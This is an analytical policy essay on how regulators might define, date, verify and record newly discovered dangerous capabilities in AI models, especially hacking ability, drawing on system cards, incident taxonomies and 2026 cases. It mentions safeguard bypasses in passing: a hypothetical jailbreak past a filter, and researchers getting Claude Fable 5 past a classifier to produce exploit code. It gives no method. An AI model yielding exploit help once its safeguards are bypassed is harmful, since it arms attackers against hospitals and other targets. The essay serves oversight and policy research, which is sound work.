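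The EPA decides whether information is new by comparing it with what the agency already has. A company should report finding a seriously toxic chemical in people's blood at higher levels than the agency knew about, but levels within the known range are not reportable. A routine toxicity test may become reportable if it shows harm at a lower dose than earlier reports did. Preliminary findings count, and a company should not hold back animal study results while it decides what they mean for people. The company doesn't have to go looking for information, but it can't ignore what a prudent company would be expected to know.

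Under a rule like this, the developer of Model M would ask whether the ability to solve 14 out of 20 tasks is dangerous, and whether the regulator already knows about it. Its earlier statements would matter much less. Having said nothing, or having given only a general caveat, would not excuse the developer from reporting, because it would not have told the regulator about the ability. The rule could also cover findings that contradicted no earlier statement, such as Irregular's discovery that GPT-5.5 could already find severe flaws in real products.

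"Dangerous and not yet reported" therefore seems to be the better test, but the regulator would need a good record of what developers had already reported, and would have to decide whether a public blog post counts as a report. It would also need to exclude trivial improvements. If it already knows that M can solve 14 out of 20 tasks, it gains little from a report that M can solve 15 with a slightly better scaffold.

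Most of the difficulty would shift to defining "dangerous". For some chemicals, the EPA can use numeric thresholds. If an oral dose below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half the test animals, the company should report the result regardless of how many people are exposed. If the dose needed is above 500 milligrams per kilogram, the result is not reportable. The nearest equivalents in AI are capability thresholds, but AI companies write those themselves and often define them in words rather than numbers.

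A regulator would still want to know whether the developer was surprised. If M's developer had forecast 60%, its testing methods may be sound. If it had expected 30% at most, those methods probably need work, and its other ratings may also be too low. The regulator could ask the developer to state in the report what it had expected and attach the document that shows it. The regulator and developer might still disagree about the baseline, but by then the regulator would know about the capability.

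## Pre-release documents as the baseline

A regulator that wants to know what a developer expected would probably start with the system card, because it is public, dated and released with the model. The 2026 cards contain many test results but far fewer statements that a later finding could clearly contradict.

### Three system cards from 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 Thinking as having High capability in hacking, though it was not certain that the model did. The model had reached a preset score on each of three tests, so the company could not rule out that level of capability.

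OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and three attempts at each of 34 flaws in web applications. It also ran the model 16 times on each of 15 simulated networks and counted a network as passed if any run succeeded. The model passed 11 of the 15. OpenAI explained the weaknesses of all three tests. For instance, the simulated networks had less clutter than real ones and lacked the monitoring that might stop an attacker halfway.

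This is a good record of what OpenAI did but a poor baseline. GPT-5.4 failed four networks, including one called Leaked Token. A model with a 17% chance of success per attempt would still fail 16 times in a row about one time in 20, so if an outsider later succeeded on Leaked Token, that would not show that OpenAI had made a mistake. It wouldn't be alarming either, since the older GPT-5.2-Codex had passed the same test. OpenAI also gave no token or time limit for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether they are trying harder than OpenAI did. The card does give a limit of 1,000 turns per challenge for Irregular's tests of the same model.

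The biology claim in the September GPT-6 Astra card is easier to check. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical. To be Critical in biology, a model must be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI ran four tests of skills that such work might need, and set a score on each that would suggest Critical capability.

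| What the model had to predict | Score pointing to Critical | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, package properly | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

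OpenAI used a version of the model without refusals for this part of the assessment. It called the threshold scores preliminary and said three were difficult to set. For those three, it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

If an outsider got GPT-6 Astra to score 0.62 on the AAV test, the model would cross OpenAI's own threshold. But OpenAI based its conclusion on all four tests and did not explain what it would conclude if the model passed only one. An outsider would also struggle to repeat the other three tests because they use unpublished laboratory data. Keeping the data private prevents a model from memorising the answers but also makes the developer's result very hard to challenge.

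Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, covers one model sold with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Its tests of whether the model could replace those experts included designing RNA sequences and, like OpenAI's, predicting whether AAV shells package properly. Anthropic states for each test whether it used the version with stricter safeguards.

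Evidence could overturn Anthropic's claim about rare experts. But the company held it "with some uncertainty", which could mean one chance in 20 of being wrong or one in three, so a regulator could not tell how surprised Anthropic would be by a contrary finding. Anthropic did act on its doubts by keeping the biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

A single model may also need several baselines. Customers can run Grok 4.20 as one agent or as a group of agents, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and a score for one agent might be a bad guide to what the group can do.

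Developers also change their documents and tests. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. One correction was to the effort setting at which the model had done best on one test. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. It also retired two of the three hacking tests it had used for GPT-5.4 six months earlier, because newer models were scoring close to the maximum. These changes are sensible, but a regulator would have to keep every version and know which one applied on the day of a discovery. It would also have to keep pace with new releases. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced upgraded models ten weeks after the September card.

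### How complete the documents are

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than some of their competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what companies had disclosed about their tests by July 2025. For biology, it found that OpenAI had given scores and compared them with those of people and other models. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests but gave no scores and almost no details, so there were no published results for anyone to contradict.

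Two projects try to set expectations for disclosure. STREAM is a proposed standard for what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on a much wider range of topics, including training data. STREAM is closer to what a baseline needs, because a company could be open about its data without revealing how hard it tried to get a model to hack.

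A claim that a model is "below High" also depends on how the company's safety policy defines High. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These are harsh standards for such a young industry, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

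Every company in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already thought of. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. If a company can redefine "High" after a discovery, the discovery may never contradict the rating it gave the model. The study covered only what companies had promised in writing, so their practice may be better or worse.

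Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow only once the Gemini 2.5 models were generally available. Anyone who discovered a capability during the preview would have had only the shorter card to compare it with. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's documents for the later Gemini 3 did not name the outside organisations that had tested it, so readers could not ask them to confirm the results.

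Samadi suggests in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that an outside reader should be able to trace a safety claim back to a measured result and forward to the remaining risk. System cards meet this standard in places, and a developer could meet it throughout by writing the card as an argument.

### Ortega's proposal

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Alejandro Ortega, 2025) proposes a US law that would require developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Developers would then have to report as an incident "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument.

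The argument starts with a general claim, for instance that the model is not an unacceptable cyber threat. More specific claims support it, such as that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Each specific claim rests on evidence, such as an uplift study in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it.

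In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help a non-expert carry out a man-in-the-middle attack (secretly intercepting the messages between two systems) on critical infrastructure. After release, the developer discovers that the model is guiding someone through such an attack on an electricity substation. The claim is evidently false, so the developer has to report the discovery, whether or not the attack causes a power cut.

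The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The first report could briefly describe what happened, the effects and what the developer has done about it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response. Later it could investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's records, and order every relevant developer to improve its protections.

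Ortega borrowed most of this rule from other dangerous industries. In 2024, for example, the operator of a nuclear plant in Connecticut told the US regulator that a secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Ortega also thinks the rule would be quicker to apply than one based on whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm. A developer's staff may know nothing about water treatment plants, but they can check whether an event conflicts with a document they wrote.

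In his longer example, a developer finds that somebody has used its model to prepare a spear-phishing attack (deceptive messages tailored to particular people) on employees of the electricity grid. In its national security case, the developer had accepted that the model could help with a cyberattack but claimed that its safeguards were robust against jailbreaks. The attack weakens that claim. Six hours after the discovery, the developer phones the agency and describes the attack and what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet happened and passes the details to the police.

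Twenty days after the report, the agency starts investigating the cause. It reads the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak that got past the filter. It builds a set of similar attacks and orders developers to test future models against them before release. The developer had never considered spear-phishing, so the agency requires it, and any other developer that overlooked the threat, to add spear-phishing to its safety case.

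The spear-phishing case is a safeguard failure and a case of misuse, but not a capability discovery, because the developer had already said that the model could help with an attack. The substation example is closer to a capability discovery, since the developer had claimed that the model couldn't provide that kind of help. A researcher could disprove the same claim without endangering the grid by having the model coach a volunteer through an attack on a replica substation, and Ortega's wording seems to cover that test as well.

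Something like a national security case already exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on models that act against their developer's wishes, which makes its argument in eight numbered claims, most of them with a section of evidence. Two of the claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the threats sufficiently. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from such models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain. Ortega's rule would have required a report as soon as Anthropic discovered an incident that weakened one of these eight claims.

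### Why developers might claim too little

Ortega concedes that his rule rewards developers for claiming as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on general claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, or that the developer's list of threats is complete. If someone then used the model to design and spread malware, the developer would have to report it even if its case never mentioned malware.

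This would catch many omissions, and the spear-phishing example shows how useful a general claim can be when the developer has missed a threat. But it is hard to tell whether a new finding weakens a general claim. For example, OpenAI could reasonably have said that XBOW's result with GPT-5 did not weaken the claim that the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, because XBOW itself did not dispute the company's assessment. A regulator might have said that it did.

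### What it takes to weaken a claim

Ortega sets no standard of evidence for "weakens" and leaves the question to further research. Taken literally, the word covers nearly every successful hack with a model. In probability theory, a finding weakens a claim if the finding is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, and nearly every such hack is at least slightly more likely if the model is dangerous than if it is safe.

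Suppose a developer is 95% confident (odds of 19 to 1) that its model can't break into well-defended networks. An anonymous post describes such a break-in, and the developer thinks a post like this is twice as likely to appear if the model does have that ability. The odds fall to 9.5 to 1, and the developer's confidence falls to about 90%. Then a respected laboratory publishes a full record of another break-in. If such a record is 20 times as likely when the model has the ability, it would by itself reduce the original 95% to about 49%. Both findings weaken the developer's claim, but it would be odd to require the developer to phone the government within 24 hours about the post.

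A regulator could require a report only when a finding would cut the developer's confidence below a stated level, say 80%. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, and a developer would be tempted to underestimate how much bad news should lower its confidence. But the developer would at least have to state its confidence as a number before release, which is more informative than "some uncertainty".

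The number of reports could also become a problem. Ortega expects that most events will not weaken any claim. This may be true of a short case made up of general claims, but it is less likely to be true of a detailed one. If a developer publishes 50 test results, each with a range that should contain 95% of repeat results, then anyone who repeats all 50 tests can expect two or three results to fall outside their ranges by chance. If ten groups do so, the developer will have about 25 contradictions to report, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the tests. The agency might then overlook a report that matters.

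Detailed claims are easy to contradict, so they produce many trivial reports. Reports are rarer when the claims are general, but there is a lot of argument over whether a claim has been contradicted. A reasonable compromise would be perhaps one or two claims for each dangerous capability, specific but with enough room that only a substantial surprise contradicts them.

### What an entry must contain

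An entry has to describe the task in enough detail for outsiders to attempt it, and preferably give them access to it. It has to state which version of the model was tested, with what tools, and whether the safeguards were on. It also has to state the elicitation budget, which covers tokens, attempts, any fine-tuning and the time people spent improving the setup. Without this, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better method or just a larger budget.

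The developer then has to predict how well the model could perform when other people use it, giving a range and stating limits on the effort involved. The entry also needs a date, to identify the version and because a forecast about other people's scaffolds will eventually become outdated. In the EU, the Model Report that developers give the AI Office before release must also include conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

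Here is how the developer of the invented Model M might write an entry about hacking, using a larger set of tasks than before.

| Part of the entry | Model M, attacks on websites |
|---|---|
| Task | Break into a web application and retrieve a hidden file, without source code or hints. 200 applications, available to outside testers on request |
| Conditions | Release version of M, refusals and filters off, plain scaffold with a browser and a command line |
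| Elicitation budget | Five attempts per application, 10 million tokens per attempt, no fine-tuning. Two engineers spent three weeks on prompts and tools |
| Result | Solved 50 of 200 at least once (25%) |
| Predicted range | 25% to 60% for anyone using any scaffold, up to five attempts and 50 million tokens per attempt, without fine-tuning |
| Contradicted by | 134 or more of the 200 solved within those limits |
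| Date | Written 12 January 2027. The prediction holds until 12 July 2027 |

The figure of 134 is the smallest number of solved applications for which the whole 95% Wilson interval lies above 60%. If a security firm solved that many within the limits, its result would contradict the entry, and the developer could not reply that it had always called its score a lower bound.

A firm that solved 150 with 500 million tokens per attempt would not contradict the entry either, because it would have exceeded the budget. Developers could exploit this by predicting only what people will achieve with very little effort, so the agency should make them justify their limits by what an attacker could afford. A run at 50 million tokens cost AISI and Irregular about $10 on average, so a limit of 1 million tokens would be hard to defend.

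## Is a discovered capability an event or a condition?

Suppose that in April 2027 a security firm gets Model M to break into 140 of the 200 test applications. The result contradicts the developer's entry, but it isn't obvious what a regulator should record as the incident. M went on sale in January and has not changed since. If the firm used a scaffold that anyone could have built in January, M could already have done this on the day of its release, and only what people knew about it changed in April.

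Most incident reporting systems are designed to record events that happened at a particular time and place and had a result, such as a plane leaving the runway or a nurse giving the wrong dose. The firm's test was also an event, but the firm attacked only practice websites and harmed nobody. The worrying part is the ability the test revealed, which is a lasting condition of the model.

### How existing definitions would classify it

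The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has definitions that cover conditions as well as events. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, explain, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or harm to people's health
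- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

M's hacking ability fits the definition of a hazard quite well. In January, the company created a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm by developing and selling the model. Perset and Aranda add that a hazard can lie in a system's design or training and can be present at any stage of its life. They may not have had capabilities in mind when they chose the word "circumstance", since their only stated reason for it is that several small incidents can add up to a serious one. But others have read the definitions broadly. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed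 a voluntary US reporting hub that would use them, and expects the hub to cover dangerous capabilities.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the definitions into a form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The person reporting must give a title, a description, supporting material, their own role, the AI system's involvement, the severity and the type of harm. "Hazard" and "serious hazard" are severity options and the date is optional, so the security firm could fill in the form for M. But the model's name and version and the steps to reproduce the result are also optional, and the form has no item for the scaffold or the token budget. A regulator could easily receive a complete form that it couldn't compare with the developer's January entry.

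The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, originally recorded only incidents, which it defines as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Its editors called this definition "eventy" in a blog post, and it left them with a backlog. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) mentions at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which had to wait until somebody documented a misidentification. A demonstration that an AI system could be fooled by altered street signs did not count either, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The editors therefore added a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

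M's ability would be an issue, because the current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) normally treats vulnerability reports and proof-of-concept attacks as issues. The finding would lead to an incident only if attackers used the ability, or if a real target came close to harm and something outside the AI system prevented it. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as nearly causing harm, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not. By the same reasoning, an attack that M's own filter blocked would probably not count as an incident.

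Hoffmann and Frase (2023) propose a similar division in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They use "harm event" for cases where harm definitely occurred, and "harm issue" for cases where it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the harm was imminent. Their example is a self-driving car that can't see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is still a harm issue, because the same failure could hurt somebody later.

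The test of M resembles the case of the empty crossing. Hoffmann and Frase require an "entity" that experienced the harm or the potential for it, and M's ability threatens nobody in particular. But no particular person was at risk at the empty crossing either, so they evidently don't apply the requirement very strictly.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also uses the term "near miss" much as safety engineers do. A break-in at a practice website is hard to call a near miss, since no serious incident was about to follow. The Code deals with new information about a model's abilities mainly through updates to the developer's risk report.

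| Scheme | Researchers demonstrate the ability on a practice target | A hospital technician stops a real attack just in time | The attack does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Incident (near harm) | Incident |
| CSET | Harm issue | Near miss, a type of harm issue | Harm event |
| EU Code | Not a near miss | Near miss | Serious incident, if the harm is serious enough |

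*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025, and the middle column helps show why. The four schemes agree much more about the demonstration. None would call it an incident, and three have another name for it. A law that requires reports of "incidents" without defining the word would therefore probably not cover capability discoveries.

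### Latent conditions

Accident researchers have long studied dangers that exist before anything goes wrong. The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which are mistakes by the people operating a system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into it. A latent condition can go unnoticed for years until it combines with an active failure.

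In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, which was an active failure. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and had no warning light to show that they were open. This was a latent condition, present on every earlier voyage. It could have been reported and fixed before the accident, and captains had in fact asked the company for such a light.

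The developer's mistake in January, when it underestimated M and sold it with safeguards suited to a weaker model, fits Reason's idea of a latent condition better than M's hacking ability does. Reason was mostly writing about weaknesses in a system's defences, and an ability is closer to the danger that the defences are there to contain. The mistake was invisible to customers, did no harm by itself and would matter only once an attacker came along. The developer can also correct the mistake, even if it can't remove the ability.

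Wei and Heim use "issue" more broadly, for any condition of a system that can become a precondition for an incident once the system is exposed to the outside world. In their framework, that exposure turns a hazard into a situation, which can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. On this account, M was a hazard before its release and has been in a hazardous situation since, and the security firm's test did not move it to a later stage.

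### Three ways to record a discovery

A regulator could treat M's ability as a standing condition and put it in a hazard register, which lists known dangers, the person responsible for each, and the measures that protect against it. This is the most accurate description, because the ability was there before anyone found it and will still be there after the report. It would also suit a hospital's security staff, who need to know what attackers can do now and have little use for the date a company found out. McGregor and colleagues see another advantage in a category below "incident". A country that punishes companies for failing to disclose incidents can waive the penalty for those that report early and decide the classification later.

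Conditions have no natural deadline, which is a problem for a register. The register could also fill up quickly, because almost any capable model could plausibly contribute to some harm. Unless its entries are as specific as the one for M, it will end up listing almost every capable model on sale.

The regulator could instead treat the discovery as the event. Nobody can report a capability they don't know about, and once somebody discovers it, other people can start to act on it. The discovery can also increase the danger if the finder publishes the scaffold. If the scaffold is new, the dangerous combination of model and software arguably did not exist before the discovery.

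According to Ortega, US nuclear regulation requires plant operators to report, among other things, "any event or condition" that sets off certain emergency systems. They must do so within one to 24 hours of discovering the problem, depending on its severity, so conditions can have reporting deadlines too. But if a deadline runs from discovery, a company can avoid it by not looking for problems. The US rule on chemicals partly prevents this, because it also covers what a prudent company would be expected to know.

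The remaining option is to treat the ability as a product flaw, like a software vulnerability. A vulnerability can also be present from the day a program is released but go unnoticed until later, and it counts as a problem even if no attacker ever uses it. Each one gets a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), usually after the finder has privately told the software's maker. McGregor and colleagues modeled their "issues" on this list. They think people shouldn't need to see an actual exposure before dealing with the vulnerability behind it.

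The comparison works less well for repairs. A software company never wanted the vulnerability and can usually patch it without removing anything its customers value, but some customers may pay for M because it is good at attacking websites. A patch that removed GPT-5's hacking ability would also have hurt XBOW and its customers. The product-flaw reading therefore suits a broken safeguard much better than a capability.

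### When the deadline starts

In the simplest case, somebody finds an ability that nobody ever misuses. Suppose the law gives a developer 15 days to report, and the security firm finishes its test of M on 5 April, tells the developer a week later, and waits while the developer repeats the test.

| What starts the clock | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| M goes on sale | 12 January | 27 January |
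| The firm finishes its test | 5 April | 20 April |
| The firm tells the developer | 12 April | 27 April |
| The developer repeats the result | 26 April | 11 May |

A strict standing-condition reading gives the date in the top row. This is absurd because the report would have been due more than two months before anyone knew there was something to report. Counting from the firm's test would hold the developer responsible for someone else's delay. Counting from the developer's own confirmation would give it a reason to confirm slowly. That leaves 12 April, when the developer first had credible information. It could send a short report by 27 April and add later whether its own tests confirmed the finding.

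A record organised around harm would have no date for this case, and probably no entry. That would be a pity, because if the developer then strengthened M's safeguards, the discovery may be why no attack followed.

Setting a reporting deadline is harder if criminals discover the capability. They might work out in February what M can do and use it against a hospital in March, and the developer might not hear about it until June. If the deadline ran from the first discovery by anyone, the developer would be in breach before it knew about the capability. The deadline therefore has to depend on what the developer knew or should have known.

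This time there is also an attack, which every scheme in the earlier table would record as an incident. The AI Incident Database would date it to March, since its editors use the date of the event, not the date anyone learned of it. But even if the hospital restores its systems and the police arrest the attackers, M will still be able to do the same for another customer. If the regulator keeps only one record, it may well close the file at that point. It needs linked records, one for the attack and one for the ability.

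### One report or ten

Suppose the firm's scaffold works equally well with ten models from six developers. A hazard register could cover the ability in a single entry that lists all ten models. If each developer's discovery is an event, there are at least six reports, because each company finds out separately. If the ability is a product flaw, there are ten flawed products.

The AI Incident Database had a similar problem when chatbots began to produce the same kinds of harm thousands of times. Its editors didn't have time to write up each case, so McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant", an incident with the same AI system, the same causes and similar harms as one already in the database. Ten different models with the same capability would not qualify as variants, because a variant has to involve the same system. But a regulator could adapt the variant identifiers, which have one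 number for the original incident and another for the variant, by using the first number for the capability and the second for the model.

A shared entry would also address an objection that developers are likely to raise. Each of the six could say that its own model adds no danger because criminals could use one of the other nine. This may be true, but if all six reason this way, the regulator never hears about an ability that is available from all of them. It seems reasonable to ask for a full report from whichever developer learns of the finding first, and a brief answer from the others about whether their models can do the same and what safeguards they have. The others still need to answer because a filter on one company's servers doesn't prevent misuse of a rival model that anyone can download.

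### Whether the entry can ever be closed

An incident normally comes to an end. Under the EU Code, developers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. They then send an update every four weeks until they resolve it and a final report within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear what would count as resolving a capability. If M's developer adds a good filter, M still has the ability, and the next jailbreak may let users access it again. If M is an open-weight model, the developer could end up sending updates every four weeks for as long as people keep copies, without having anything new to report.

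A newly discovered capability can be worth reporting even after the model has been withdrawn. Suppose M is a closed model that the developer stops selling in May, and a new test on the stored copy in July shows for the first time how well M could hack. Customers can no longer use M, so the standing condition is over and there is no current hazard to list in a register. The discovery still shows that the January tests missed something, and M's successor, presumably on sale by then, may well have the same ability. The developer can also search its old records for customers who used M to hack. If people had downloaded M's weights, withdrawal would not have ended the condition, and the register entry would have to stay open.

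It would therefore make sense to close the report and the register entry at different times. The developer's report can close once it has corrected its assessment of M, decided what safeguards M needs and warned the people at risk. The register entry should stay open as long as people can access the ability and the warning is useful to somebody. For an open-weight model that could be years, but probably not forever, because defenders fix the weaknesses that the model exploits and newer models make the ability common. For example, OpenAI thought it worth reporting in 2023 that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails, but people now expect models to be able to do this and wouldn't need a register entry about it.

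## How a claimed discovery is checked

Before a regulator warns hospitals about Model M, somebody has to check the security firm's claim. People who test AI models sometimes exaggerate what they have found, and so do the companies that sell the models. But checking takes time, and if the claim is true, attackers may already be using the ability.

### Six questions

The checker should start with the full record of M's runs, to see whether M really broke into 140 applications. The score alone isn't enough, because a scoring program might give M a point for printing something that only looks like the hidden file, or M might have found the file in a folder that the testers forgot to protect.

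Someone else should then repeat the test, because people tend to publish their best results. If M's true success rate is 60%, it will solve at least 14 of 20 tasks about a quarter of the time. A firm that runs ten such tests and publishes only the best therefore has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of publishing a result that good. For this reason, the firm should report every attempt, as Heelan did with o3.

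If the result holds up, the checker needs to know how much of it came from the model. A swap test separates the model's contribution from the scaffold's, but people may also have helped by telling the agent where to look, discarding its bad ideas or repairing its code. The model may also have reproduced answers from its training data. Testing the model on applications written after its training ended would rule that out.

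The result must also go beyond the baseline, which for M is the developer's January entry. The usual mistake is to compare results from different conditions or model versions. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. About a month after the model's launch, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10.

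Even a model that scores far above the baseline may add little to what attackers can do with other tools, an objection Rohlf raised to the early claims about GPT-4. Somebody should therefore test other models and ordinary hacking tools on M's 200 applications. They may have to repeat the test a few months later, since today's advanced capability may become commonplace, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out.

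The last question is whether the ability would matter in a real attack, where somebody may be defending the network. AISI's tests showed that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than earlier models, but not that it could reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

A claim can fail these checks in different ways. There is nothing to report if M never broke in, but if five other models can do the same thing, the claim is true and the problem extends beyond M.

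### Could small models have found the Mythos flaws?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by itself. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and another had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17. The model had also built an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw that gave an attacker complete control of the machine.

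In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that small, cheap models could do much of this. Fort works for AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding flaws. The company gave eight models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the full chain of errors.

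A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE responded by running six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that reports flaws in most code will usually report one when the code really is flawed. Fort accepted that this was a fair test, and replied that the software around a model has to catch such errors.

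AISLE had also done much of the searching itself when it selected the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which another security company gave five models the entire file. None found the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw without very revealing hints. Vidoc Security reproduced the FreeBSD flaw with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the OpenBSD flaw only with Opus, for less than $30 per file. Both models only partly reproduced two other Mythos flaws.

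*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) reports a more controlled test, where each model received the file containing the flaw but no further directions. GPT-5.5 found two of the six flaws, Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. The study also counted real flaws that a model reported while looking for a different one, which a simple success rate would have left out.

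Most of these results make sense if recognising a flaw is much easier than finding one. A good scaffold can make flaws easier to find by selecting what the model looks at. In *Code-Augur* (2026), an open-weight DeepSeek model in a specialised scaffold found a flaw that Mythos had reported in the wolfSSL encryption library. The search took about two hours and cost $1.39. This is only one flaw, but it supports Fort's view that the system around the model matters a great deal.

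Anthropic's claim seems to have been right about building exploits. Fort acknowledged that AISLE's experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish. Epoch AI, a research group that collected about fifteen hacking benchmarks, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. Anthropic's claim about finding flaws seems harder to assess, because the public evidence doesn't separate the model's contribution from that of its scaffold and search budget.

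Mythos's lead was also short. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Both were based on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against hacking, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

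Within days, researchers at Amazon got past one of the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and in one case also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and people familiar with Amazon's side of the story say it told Anthropic about the finding promptly. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but also stressed that the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models, were a concern. In public, Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and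 that it doesn't discuss the details. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguard separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the safeguard or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

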